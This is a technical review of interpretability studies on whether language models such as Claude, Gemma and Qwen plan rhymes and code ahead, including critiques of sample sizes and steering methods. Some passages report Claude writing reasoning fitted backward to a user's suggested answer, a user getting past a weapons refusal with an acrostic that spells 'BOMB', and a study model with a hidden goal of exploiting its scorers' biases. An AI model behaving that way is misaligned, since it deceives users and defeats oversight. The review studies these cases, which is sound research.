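Lindsey and colleagues remark that they found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated, which is the closest the original work comes to giving a rate. For the other half, they suggest that their transcoder may have had no features for the words Claude had planned, or that Claude may not always plan. If the transcoder lacked those features, Claude plans more often than the figure suggests.

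The figure could also be too high, because it counts poems in which the researchers found features for a later word, which is the first of the four claims about planning. In the carrot couplet, they also showed that such features affected the wording of the line. They don't report the same test for each of the other poems, so in some of them the features may have had no influence on the words leading up to the later word. The true share of poems with planning could therefore be above or below a half.

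The researchers don't say how many poems they investigated, and the uncertainty in their result depends heavily on that number. If 5 out of 10 poems had planned-word features, a 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying share would run from about 24 to 76 percent. With 50 out of 100, it would run from about 40 to 60 percent. These intervals were calculated for this report using Wilson's method, not taken from the paper, and they assume that the researchers drew the poems at random from a larger collection. If they had picked poems that seemed likely to have these features, even 100 poems would give a narrow interval around a misleading estimate.

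With 10 poems, the data are consistent with a model that plans on anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of poems. "About half" could also mean 4 or 6 of the 10, which would shift that range.

### Injecting words into 25 poems

The sample is clearer for the injection test, in which Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" and "green" at the planning site in 25 randomly chosen poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

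Seventy percent of 25 is 17.5, so the cases can't be single poems unless the researchers rounded the figure. If they tried both words in every poem, there were 50 trials and 35 successes, which would give an interval of about 56 to 81 percent. The count of 50 is an assumption, and the interval is again simple arithmetic. It also treats the trials as independent, but two trials on the same poem probably aren't, because both words might fail if the model strongly favors the poem's original rhyme. If both words always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 25 independent trials, and the interval would widen to about 50 to 84 percent.

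The researchers seem to have counted generously, since they include the line about a "timid hare" among their successes. Somewhat fewer than 70 percent of the lines may therefore have ended in exactly the injected word. But chance is not a plausible explanation for the result. The examples come from four poems, whose original second lines ended in "night", "all", "might" and "flawed". Without the injection, Claude would have had almost no reason to end any of them in "rabbit" or "green", neither of which rhymes with any of the first lines.

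The printed lines also suggest how Claude accommodates a new ending. Three of the four written for "rabbit" compare something to a rabbit, as the carrot couplet does. In one, stories "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", where "hop and bounce" clearly prepares for the last word. Other lines prepare less for their endings. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the new line is "who tried to be helpful and green", and nothing in it leads up to "green". The researchers chose to show these few successes, so we can't tell in how many of the 25 poems the earlier words of the line would prepare for the new ending.

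The test is therefore good evidence that Claude's ability to use a word placed at the planning site isn't limited to one couplet. It doesn't measure how often Claude puts a word there itself, because the researchers injected the word. The 70 percent success rate also depends on how strongly they steered. A stronger injection might have worked in some of the 30 percent of poems where the test failed, so those failures don't show that Claude improvises those poems.

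### A chain of thought fitted to an answer

Lindsey and colleagues say they saw Claude work backward from a goal in two examples. One is the couplet. In the other, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, said they had solved the problem by hand, and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude can't calculate such a cosine directly. It wrote out its reasoning step by step and gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that makes the final answer 4.

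The graph traces the digit 8 to features for the suggested 4 and for division by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Claude's response away from 0.8, so they influenced the step. A reader couldn't have learned this from the output alone, because the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.76, which also rounds to 0.8, and a model that made a decent estimate could have written the same thing.

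The researchers then changed the answer that the user suggested, and Claude consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new answer. For comparison, they used a problem that Claude can solve, which involves the square root of 0.64. Claude always computed the square root of 64 correctly and reached the right answer, whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself. Changing the suggested answer is a useful test because it varies the goal through ordinary text, without the unnatural feature strengths that steering often requires.

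The case supports the third claim, that a later target shapes what comes before it, in a task that doesn't involve rhyme. But it gives little evidence about whether Claude forms plans of its own. Here the user supplied the target, whereas in the couplet Claude had to come up with "rabbit", which wasn't in the prompt. The "5" features also drew partly on the phrase "Multiplying this by 5" in Claude's own response, and since attention can't reach later tokens, Claude must have written that phrase before the digit under study. Both numbers were already in the text, so Claude could have divided one by the other when it needed the result, without storing anything in advance. The rule that Nainani and colleagues use, which excludes words already in the prompt, would disqualify the 4 as a planned token.

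The researchers acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why Claude attended to the user's answer, because the attention patterns were held fixed.

In another case from the same paper, Claude seems not to have planned the word it wrote. A user tried to get around Claude's refusal to help with weapons by asking it to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. Claude wrote "BOMB", but in the graph, separate groups of features promoted the letters and nothing represented the whole word beforehand. The researchers conclude that the model "doesn't know what it plans to say until it actually says it". The graph might have missed a representation of the word. But Claude also had about a 10 percent chance of writing something like "BOMH" or "BOMBO",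 which is easier to explain if it was building the word piece by piece.

### Why recurrence is hard to count

To find out how often a mechanism occurs, researchers have to recognize it in different prompts. Transcoder features make this difficult because what a person would regard as one role is often divided among several narrower features, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found that each feature was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context in which "during" comes next.

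The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder therefore makes it harder to tell whether two prompts involve the same mechanism, even though it leaves less of the computation in error nodes.

Suppose a model uses the same mechanism to plan a rhyme on every poem, but the transcoder splits it into three features, each active on a different third of the poems. Anyone who counts only one of these features will conclude that the model uses the mechanism a third of the time. Grouping the three into a supernode would fix the count, but someone has to decide which features belong together, and Ameisen and colleagues note that different members of a group may be active on different prompts. If the rule for membership is too loose, researchers can find "the same" mechanism almost anywhere. This problem is especially acute for planned words, because they tend to differ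 from poem to poem and only their role could recur.

Even when features recur across prompts, how often they recur depends on whether we count all active features or only those in the pruned graphs. In their antonym study, which used prompts in English, French and Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues identified 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Twenty of these (74 percent) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37 percent) appeared in all three pruned graphs, because a feature can be active without influencing the output enough to survive pruning. For poems, counting active features would probably overstate how often Claude uses a planned word, while counting features in pruned graphs could miss weaker uses. The researchers consider the generalization they found across prompts a lower bound, because two distinct features may contribute to the same mechanism.

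Counting is much simpler when the question concerns a single feature. Lindsey and colleagues studied another model, which had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the systems that score its answers, and found a feature that represents those biases. The feature was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only 1 of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. No comparable count exists for planned words in Claude's poems.

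Patel and colleagues tested a newer method on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, where they knew which intermediate step to look for. Their automatic grouping found that step in 97 of the 100 graphs. They checked the other three by hand and found that the step was present but ungrouped in two, and absent from the pruned graph in one. The same kind of count for rhymes would be harder, because researchers can't always know in advance which word a model has planned.

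*Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a way to pool graphs for one fact over several phrasings. It tracks features instead of nodes, because token positions change with the wording, and discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. It then combines each feature's scores s over the m phrasings with a power mean:

pooled score = ((s₁^ρ + … + s_m^ρ) ÷ m)^(1/ρ)

A low ρ favors features that recur across phrasings, and a high ρ favors features that have a strong effect on at least one. If one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the other three, their pooled scores are 1 and 0.25 when ρ is ½, and 1 and 2 when ρ is 2. The same approach could separate features that Claude uses on many first lines ending in "grab it" from those that matter only when the line mentions a carrot. It would still give low recurrence scores to features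 in a split group.

Splitting doesn't always hide what prompts have in common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts, such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs differed in their less important parts, but the features that best predicted a probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This shows a shared core, but not that every prompt uses it, because a feature can be that much more common than a random one and still be missing from many graphs.

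### What a single case can establish

The couplet doesn't have to be typical to serve as a counterexample to the view that language models never plan. Nor does it matter that the researchers selected a success, if their tests on it are sound. The word assembled from initials is a similar counterexample to the opposite claim, that Claude always represents a whole word before it starts to write it, though that case depends more on what was missing from the graph.

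One case tells us little about how often the model plans. Suppose someone picks one poem at random and finds that the model planned it. The probability of that outcome equals the true rate, so at the usual 5 percent threshold it rules out only rates below 5 percent. On its own, the couplet shows only that the rate isn't zero, because the researchers chose it for publication after seeing its graph.

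There is still reason to expect planning on other prompts, because a model uses the same weights on every text and training seems unlikely to produce a mechanism for preparing rhymes that works only in poems about carrots and rabbits. The injections support this only for the part of the mechanism that uses a planned word. The same weights may also implement different mechanisms on different prompts. Franco and colleagues found that a single attention head responded to different cues on nearly identical sentences.

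Lindsey and colleagues likewise say they suspect similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but can't guarantee it. I think their evidence supports saying that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes. "Often" is plausible, but it is based on half of an unknown number of poems. The public statement that Claude "will plan" goes further than either figure supports.

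## Does a smaller model plan on the same couplet, or when writing code?

The couplet experiments covered one model, which nobody outside Anthropic can examine in the same way. Nainani and colleagues gave the same couplet to Gemma 2 2B, Google's open model with about 2 billion parameters, and had it write short Python programs. They wanted a fixed test for planning that works on any text, so that researchers don't have to judge each graph by eye. Using this test, they found no planning on the couplet but some in the programs.

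### Two criteria

The test uses sparse autoencoders to express the output of each of Gemma's 26 MLPs as features, with 16,384 per layer. Suppose the model is about to write one token (the next token) and will write another further on (the later token). A feature at an earlier position counts as planning for the later token if it meets two criteria.

**Future-token encoding** requires the later token to be among the K tokens that the feature promotes most. The ranking comes from comparing the feature's output direction, the vector it adds to the model's activity when active, with the stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. In the published examples, K is 10.

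**Precursor influence** concerns what happens when researchers steer against the feature. They subtract a multiple of its output direction at its layer and position, then let the model write the text again. The feature meets the criterion if:

1. the next token changes,
2. at least one token between the next token and the later token changes, and
3. the later token disappears from the output.

Read literally, the second condition requires at least one token in between. There is no such token when a model writes "an" because "accountant" will follow, so the sentences in which Hanna and Ameisen found the clearest planning wouldn't qualify.

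### From a circuit to the earliest planning moment

Checking every feature at every layer and position would take about 43 million tests for a prompt of 100 tokens (26 × 16,384 × 100). The paper's figure of 4.2 million seems to be a slip. Nainani and colleagues therefore narrow the search in five steps:

1. They find a circuit for the next token. They estimate how much setting each feature to zero would lower that token's probability, then keep the features with the largest effects until these recover at least 60 percent of the original prediction with all the others at zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 features, counting a feature separately at each position.
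2. They keep the features that meet future-token encoding for some later token. Features at the same layer and position that point to the same token form a group, with about 50 members on average.
3. They steer against each group at several strengths and keep the groups that meet precursor influence without reducing the output to nonsense.
4. They move backward through the positions where a surviving group is active, removing one feature at a time until the criterion fails. The last feature whose removal still deletes the later token marks the earliest moment of planning.
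5. They steer the remaining features again at the point where the later token is due, to find those that matter only then.

Running the model once for every feature in step 1 would be too slow, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the next token's probability responds to small changes in a feature. For a feature with activity a, the estimate is

estimated effect = −a × average gradient at ten points between a and 0

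Each feature then gets one of four labels. It is *planning* if it meets both criteria for a token that isn't in the prompt. It is *improvisation* if it points to a later token but affects the output only when the model is about to produce that token. A feature that points to no later token is *neither*, though it may still be essential, for example for keeping the syntax correct.

The fourth label, *can't say*, is for ambiguous results. In one task, the model had to find the tuples (short fixed lists) whose elements are all divisible by a given number. Features pointing to "for" met both criteria, but "for" was already in the text. In another task, steering against the minus sign produced line after line of quotation marks. Nainani and colleagues leave such cases out of their counts. Programs reuse a small set of words, so excluding words already in the text probably removes some real plans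 along with the false ones.

### "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit"

Given the couplet, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers applied their test to the predictions leading up to "habit" and found no features that met both criteria.

They then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand. It has about 26,000 features, including one set for speech sounds such as "et" and another for expressions of compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". The features pointing to "habit" mattered only at the last step, and steering against them didn't change the words before it. Nainani and colleagues' working hypothesis is that the model improvises, with cues from sound and meaning combining late to determine the rhyme.

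The line's wording fits this account. "A tasty treat, a crunchy" describes a carrot and doesn't prepare for "habit", whereas Claude's "His hunger was like a starving" suits a rabbit. This is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the intervention results.

The compulsion features also weaken the argument that association can't explain "habit" in Claude's graph. Although habits may have nothing to do with carrots, they are related to *having to* grab one. Gemma's circuit suggests that the first line can make "habit" more likely through its meaning as well as its sound, and the same could be true in Claude. The rhyme features in Claude's graph are still evidence that sound contributed.

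The Gemma result comes from one couplet, but Jacopin tested the base version, without instruction tuning, with a method that doesn't depend on finding the right features. The poems came in pairs that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin replaced all the activity on the newline after that word, at every layer, with the activity from the other poem, then let the model write the fourth line. Of 1,260 lines, 11 took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. If this model plans its rhymes, it doesn't seem to rely on the newline to do so.

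A smaller model could still store the rhyme at the last word of the previous line. Maar and colleagues steered the rhyme from that position in all 23 models they tested, including Gemma 2 models, and concluded that all of them plan. Their disagreement with Nainani and colleagues is partly about definitions, since only Maar and colleagues think a plan for a rhyme sound is enough to count as planning.

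### Planning a program

For the programming tasks, Nainani and colleagues used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python exercises. Each comes with unit tests, which run the finished function on examples and check its answers. They selected tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves and analyzed the first 60. In an appendix, they instead report using all 120 tasks the model solves, so the number analyzed is somewhat uncertain.

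One task is to sort a list of school subjects and marks, such as ('English', 88), by the second element of each pair. Python's `sorted` function goes by the first element unless the program specifies otherwise. The model's solution was

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

The part after the comma makes Python sort the pairs by x[1], which is the second element of each pair x because Python counts from zero. The digit 1 does not appear in the prompt.

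Nainani and colleagues examined the model just after it had written `return sorted(marks`, when it was about to add the comma. A feature in the first layer promotes "1" more than any other token, so it meets the first criterion. It is active on the word "sorted", eleven tokens before the model writes the 1. When the researchers steered strongly against "1", the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, and the function ended there, without the 1 or the tokens leading up to it. The new program sorts by subject name and fails its tests. The researchers conclude that the model adds the comma because it is planning to write the 1.

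However, the three conditions aren't independent here. Once the model closes the bracket, it can no longer write the 1, so any disturbance that made it close the bracket early would have met all three. Replacing "1" with "0" would be a better test. If the model is planning which element to sort by, it should still add the comma and then write `x[0]`.

Another task gives more convincing evidence. The model has to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, such as 321 from 1, 2 and 3, and its solution begins with `digits.sort()`. A feature in layer 17, active just before the model writes "digits", points to "sort". When the researchers steered against this feature, the model wrote a complete and readable but incorrect program that went through the list and returned the largest single digit. The plan is short, since only the dot separates "digits" from "sort", so it resembles choosing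 "an" before "accountant" more than choosing a rhyme before writing a line of verse.

The test classified 24 of the 60 tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 didn't get a clear label, and we can't count them as cases without planning. The share of tasks on which the model planned could be anywhere from 22 percent, if it planned on none of those 36, to 82 percent, if it planned on all of them. Both figures depend on all 13 planning labels being correct.

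Nainani and colleagues found that the model switches between planning and improvisation within one program, sometimes from one token to the next, and they found no clear rule for when it does each. They don't say how much planning makes a task a planning task, so it is also unclear what a label for a whole task means.

### Does instruction tuning create planning?

The researchers also gave the 24 classified tasks to the base model. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the labels were unrelated to the base model's success, a split this uneven would occur about 1.6 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The difference is therefore probably real, but planning may not be the reason for it, because tasks on which a model needs to plan may simply be harder.

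The base model still planned on many of these tasks, and the researchers describe two ways its plans went wrong. In one task, the model had to give the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The base model had features pointing to the 2 in this formula, but it also had features pointing to a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

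On the largest-number task, the base model planned for "max" and never sorted the digits. Suppressing the instruction-tuned model's plan to sort made it give the same wrong answer as the base model. Nainani and colleagues suggest from these cases that instruction tuning helps a model choose among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The base model's planning supports the claim that this ability doesn't come from tuning. The evidence that tuning helps a model choose among plans is mainly two worked examples.

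### What the search could miss

A circuit that recovers 60 percent of a prediction could leave out a planning feature, because a planned ending may contribute little to any one word. Hanna and Ameisen found that even when a model correctly wrote "an", the features for the coming noun had only a small share of the influence on that choice. They think much of the rest came from features that promote both "a" and "an". A circuit might reach 60 percent with those features alone.

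Nainani and colleagues say they start from the next token because a feature with no influence on it can't meet the precursor criterion. That is true, but a feature with a weak influence can meet the criterion, because strong steering can make a small effect decisive. They say that their search preserves almost all genuine planning positions, but they don't report testing this on a case where they already knew the plan.

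The 60 percent threshold may matter less for the couplet than it seems. According to the paper's appendix, the autoencoders allow 32 active features at each layer and position, or 832 per position across all layers. A circuit of 26,000 features would then include every active feature at about 31 positions, roughly the length of the couplet up to "habit". If so, the circuit left out very little, and a missing plan would more likely be in the part of the MLP output that the autoencoders don't reconstruct. But the published numbers don't fit together well, since an average group of 50 features at one layer and position would exceed the limit of 32.

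Nainani and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned model, so the autoencoders could also miss something. The researchers acknowledge this possible mismatch and cite earlier work in which autoencoders usually transferred between such versions.

The top-K rule has a different weakness, because it judges a feature only by the tokens it promotes directly. A feature that represents rabbits might mainly promote words that often follow "rabbit", and promote "rabbit" itself only through other features at later positions. To catch such cases, Hanna and Ameisen also accept a feature if the planned word appears in at least 5 of the 10 texts that activate it most.

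The rule can also miss a plan that isn't for one particular token, such as a plan to rhyme with "-abit", to compare the man to an animal, or to solve a programming problem by recursion, where a function calls itself. It would label the features for such a plan "neither" unless a later token happened to be among their top ten. The couplet result is therefore evidence against an early plan for "habit", but much weaker evidence against broader plans.

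The rule can also wrongly count a feature as evidence of planning. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both criteria even though only one of their top ten tokens appeared later in the program and the others were unrelated to the task. They think such features respond to several unrelated things, and suggest counting only features with a clearer interpretation.

### Changing a program without removing a plan

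The tetrahedral-number task shows how steering can mislead. The instruction-tuned model's solution was

`return (n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`

Nainani and colleagues looked at the point before the first opening parenthesis and traced a plan for the later 2 back to a first-layer feature on the word "find", 162 tokens earlier. When they steered against this feature, the model wrote `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` instead. That program returns *n*, so it gives 5 rather than 35 for the fifth tetrahedral number.

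But the feature on "find" can't represent a plan for this formula. The instruction is "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and at "find" the model can't use the words that follow. It has read only that it is an expert Python programmer who must write a function to find something. The prompt about divisible tuples, an unrelated task, begins with the same words, so the activity on "find" would be the same there.

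The steering must therefore have changed the program in some other way. Later positions may have attended to "find" and picked up a signal that strongly suppressed the digit 2. That would fit the result, because a correct recursive solution would have to add n(n + 1)/2, which also contains a 2. Or the steering may have damaged the model's representation of the instruction, making a simpler program more likely. In either case, the feature would meet the criterion for precursor influence without being part of a plan.

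The model may still have planned the formula later, after reading "tetrahedral". The search moves backward from the formula and reports the earliest position that passes, so a false result on "find" could hide a real plan closer to the formula. The token the researchers steered against is also in some doubt, because the appendix gives it as "1", not "2". If the appendix is correct, the result doesn't meet the third condition, since the steered program still contains a 1.

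Nainani and colleagues recognize that steering can push a model into an unnatural state. Their main safeguard is to exclude degenerate output, and they suggest automating this with limits on repetition and on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. These checks would catch endless quotation marks, but not a fluent program that is wrong because the steering disrupted something other than a plan.

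The minus-sign result answers this concern better, because a strong disturbance can break a program in many ways but is unlikely to turn a wrong formula into the right one. However, the researchers don't report a control that steers along random directions, which would show how often a disturbance of the same size meets all three conditions by accident. They could run this control at the same layers and positions in the 13 planning tasks. If random directions often produced readable programs without the later token, some of the 13 tasks would probably not involve planning.

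## How often do planning circuits appear when many prompts and models are tested?

Gemma 2 2B may have failed to plan the carrot couplet because it is small, because that couplet is a poor example, or because the test was too strict. Three 2026 studies help separate these explanations because each covers many prompts and open models of several sizes, though their results appear to disagree. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in couplets even in a model with 14 billion parameters, while Maar and colleagues reported planning in all 23 models they tested, some with only 1 billion. Ma and Rui found that only one of their 14 models used the rhyme information at the newline.

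### Choosing "an" before the noun

The easiest cases to test are sentences in which one word has to agree with the next. Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of them for five models in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters:

- 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" to suit the noun.
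- 360 subtraction problems, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where it must choose "is" or "are" to suit the number.
- 411 descriptions in Spanish, where it must choose "el" or "la" to suit the noun's gender.

In the first set, "a" is correct 353 times, so a model could score 77 percent without planning by always writing "a". The 105 sentences that need "an" are therefore the real test. The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. Among the larger models, accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the largest exceeded 80 percent. On the subtraction problems that need "is", the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance and the two larger models were always right. In Spanish, no model chose "la" correctly more than about 60 percent of the time.

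When the researchers supplied the verb, even the wrong one, the small models nearly always gave the right number, so the difficulty of the sums doesn't explain their failures. When these models chose the verb themselves, they wrote things like "there are 1 dog". By contrast, the largest model often changed the number to fit when it received the wrong verb.

The attribution graphs suggest that the small models lack enough active features for the coming noun. In sentences that need "an", the two smallest models had few of these features. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they chose "an" correctly and far fewer when they didn't, while the largest had many either way. Steering these features changed the article in both the mid-sized models and the largest, so the mechanism seems to exist in the mid-sized models even though it doesn't work reliably there. Steering had almost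 no effect on sentences that need "a", probably because a model writes "a" by default.

Results in other languages were mixed. The Spanish prompts activated few features for the noun, and steering those features had little effect. Chinese has measure words, which work like "head" in "four head of cattle" and depend on the noun that follows. Using ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and raised those for another's. The models switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20 to 52 percent of cases, and larger models generally switched more often.

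These experiments cover far more prompts than the original work on Claude, but they don't show how often models plan. The researchers report the average effect of steering, not the number of sentences in which the noun's features determined the article. A model can also write "an" correctly for other reasons. In each of these tasks, the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects, while a line of verse requires planning much further ahead.

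### How Qwen-3 finds its rhymes

For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each of the five models then wrote second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time and at least matched the vowel about 80 percent of the time. The researchers took up to 100 rhyming couplets per model and traced a graph back from the final word of each. They selected couplets based on rhyme, so this sample doesn't have the bias toward readable graphs that affects Anthropic's published examples.

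The graphs for the larger models shared a sequence of steps. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning. Later in the line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active. These cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, which carries the rhyme into the second. For instance, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Features for the "-ayed" sound reached the second line only about halfway through.

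A graph with fixed attention can't show that the near-end features direct the model's attention, so the researchers tested this by steering:

- When they raised the near-end features to five times their normal activity early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- When they set the features to −5 times their normal activity, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20 percent of the time, on couplets that had all rhymed before.
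- When they redirected five attention heads away from the end of the first line, rhyming also fell, though by less.

This looks like improvisation, because the rhyme information stays at the end of the first line until the model uses it. But the rhyme might still influence the words before the rhyming word, so Hanna and Ameisen also steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line toward a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters adopted the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, or up to 60 percent if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. Their steered lines also diverged from the original wording earlier than lines resampled without steering. In the two smallest models, steering changed the wording no more than resampling did.

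In the larger models, then, the rhyme affects some of the words in between, but as described earlier, those changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. It is less clear whether the original wording had prepared for the original rhyme. When the researchers turned steering off and had the models complete the steered lines, the original rhyme returned nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent for the original lines. The difference could reflect such preparation, but the researchers had used only couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, which almost guaranteed the higher figure.

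A small minority of the largest model's graphs contained features for a specific upcoming word. In one, a "night" feature was active before the model had finished writing "in the night". The researchers used these features to steer the children's stories mentioned earlier. At most about 10 percent of the resulting continuations contained the feature's word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

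### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues wanted measures that don't require a transcoder, so that they could compare more models. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and included both the base and instruction-tuned versions of nearly all of them. Claude wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". The researchers used 85 of each to calculate steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they calculated

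steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity on "-ight" lines − average activity on "-ing" lines)

They added this vector at one layer and one position, either the last word of the first line or the newline. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position with the strongest effect, which tends to overstate the result. They tested 20 pairs of rhymes and sampled 1,000 second lines for each.

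Steering the last word worked in every model. The steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines had the correct one, except in the models that were worst at rhyming. The researchers then used three methods to examine the words in between.

The first measure is how much of the line changes. At each token of an ordinary second line, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. They counted the tokens at which the most probable next token changed, and those at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded 1:

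divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a token's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering. Using natural logarithms, the divergence would be about 1 if steering cut a token's probability from 100 to 37 percent. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally had more of these changes.

Models of different sizes were much more alike in how early in the line the first change occurred. In one line from Gemma3 27B, steering changed the most probable second word, from "Now it" to "Now all", though the larger shifts in probability came later.

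Steering can change a line's wording without making it suit the new rhyme, so the researchers also used the fill-in test, in which a model sees only the second line without its last word. All 23 models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, defined as the average frequency of the other rhyme families. Models completed steered lines with the new rhyme nearly as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one.

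This is the main evidence that even small models choose words that lead up to a rhyme. But the test removes only the last word, so a line could pass even if only the word or two before it led up to the ending. Some of the effect could also come from meaning. Many "-ight" words concern light and darkness, so a steering vector calculated from lines ending in them may encode that subject as well as the sound. A line about the moon would then tend to end in "light" even if the model ignored rhyme.

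The researchers also asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale". Steering toward the other noun shifted the article in the expected direction in all 23 models. In a small experiment, Gemma3 27B had to complete "Now there" after the question "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering toward an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. As a control, the researchers put "is" into the prompt without steering. The model never continued with "1", so the change of verb alone didn't cause the change of number. Across the whole test set, though, steering changed the number only occasionally.

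### Information at the newline

Ma and Rui tested separately whether a model holds the rhyme at the newline and whether it uses it there. To test the first, they trained linear probes, which calculate a probability for every possible last word from the activity h at one layer and position:

probabilities = softmax(W × h + b)

Training adjusts the weights W and b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers trained the probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the line that the model itself had written, and tested them on another 200. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight positions ahead, about the average distance from the newline to the rhyme. Those probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

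If the model stores information about the rhyme specifically at the newline, a probe should be more accurate there than at the first word of the next line. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest difference in accuracy at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the difference could have been zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family. Larger models have more layers at which a large difference could appear, but this probably explains little of the rise.

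Use of the newline did not grow in the same way. Only Gemma-3-27B often adopted another couplet's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced its activity at the newline. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma never did, and Llama 3.1 70B, by far the largest model in the study, did so in 2 percent of samples. Replacing the activity on the last word of the first line worked much more often. In the Qwen3 family, it worked in 1 percent of samples at 0.6 billion parameters, 42 percent at 4 billion and 76 percent at 32 billion.

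Maar and colleagues found that steering the newline worked well in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B but not in their other models. Nobody has established why. Size can't be the deciding factor, since a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters uses the newline and a Llama model with 70 billion doesn't.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the rhyme at the newline to five attention heads that read it from the end of the first line. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, but replacing all five together gave the other rhyme in 46 percent of samples. A stricter version, which passed on only what the heads had read from the last word, gave 57 percent, close to the 63 percent they got by replacing everything at the newline at the best single layer. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads had no effect. These results explain how the rhyme gets to the newline, which the graph of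 the carrot couplet couldn't show for Claude.

The replacement test covered only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent across them. Each prompt already included the first three words of the second line, and Ma and Rui counted only whether the last word had the new rhyme. Their results therefore show that Gemma-3-27B can use the rhyme at the newline to choose the last word, but not that the rhyme shapes the words before it.

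| Study | Models | Prompts | Where the researchers found the plan or rhyme | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen, agreement | 5 Qwen-3 models, 0.6–14B | 458 (a/an), 360 (is/are), 411 (el/la) | Last word of the prompt | Representation, use, effect on the word before | Reliable "an" only at 14B and "is" from 8B; weak in Spanish |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Same | 985 first lines; up to 100 graphs per model | End of the first line, then late in the second | Representation, use, effect on the words between | About 40% adopt a steered rhyme at 8–14B; little preparation for it |
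| Maar and colleagues, couplets | 23 models, 1–32B | 1,050 first lines, 200 of them for testing | Last word of the first line; also the newline in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Representation, use, effect on the words between | All models pass, larger ones more strongly |
| Ma and Rui, probes | 14 models, 0.6–70B | 1,000 for training, 200 for testing | Last word and newline | Representation | Newline signal grows with size |
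| Ma and Rui, replacement | Same | 5 pairs | Last word; newline only in Gemma-3-27B | Use | 67% at the newline in that model, 7% or less in the others |

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Like Llama 3.1 70B, Llama-3 8B can hold information about a later word without seeming to use it. Hanna and Ameisen found this in prose, when they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Probes reading the activity at the end of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose. For Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 percent of the time and usually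 kept the original one.

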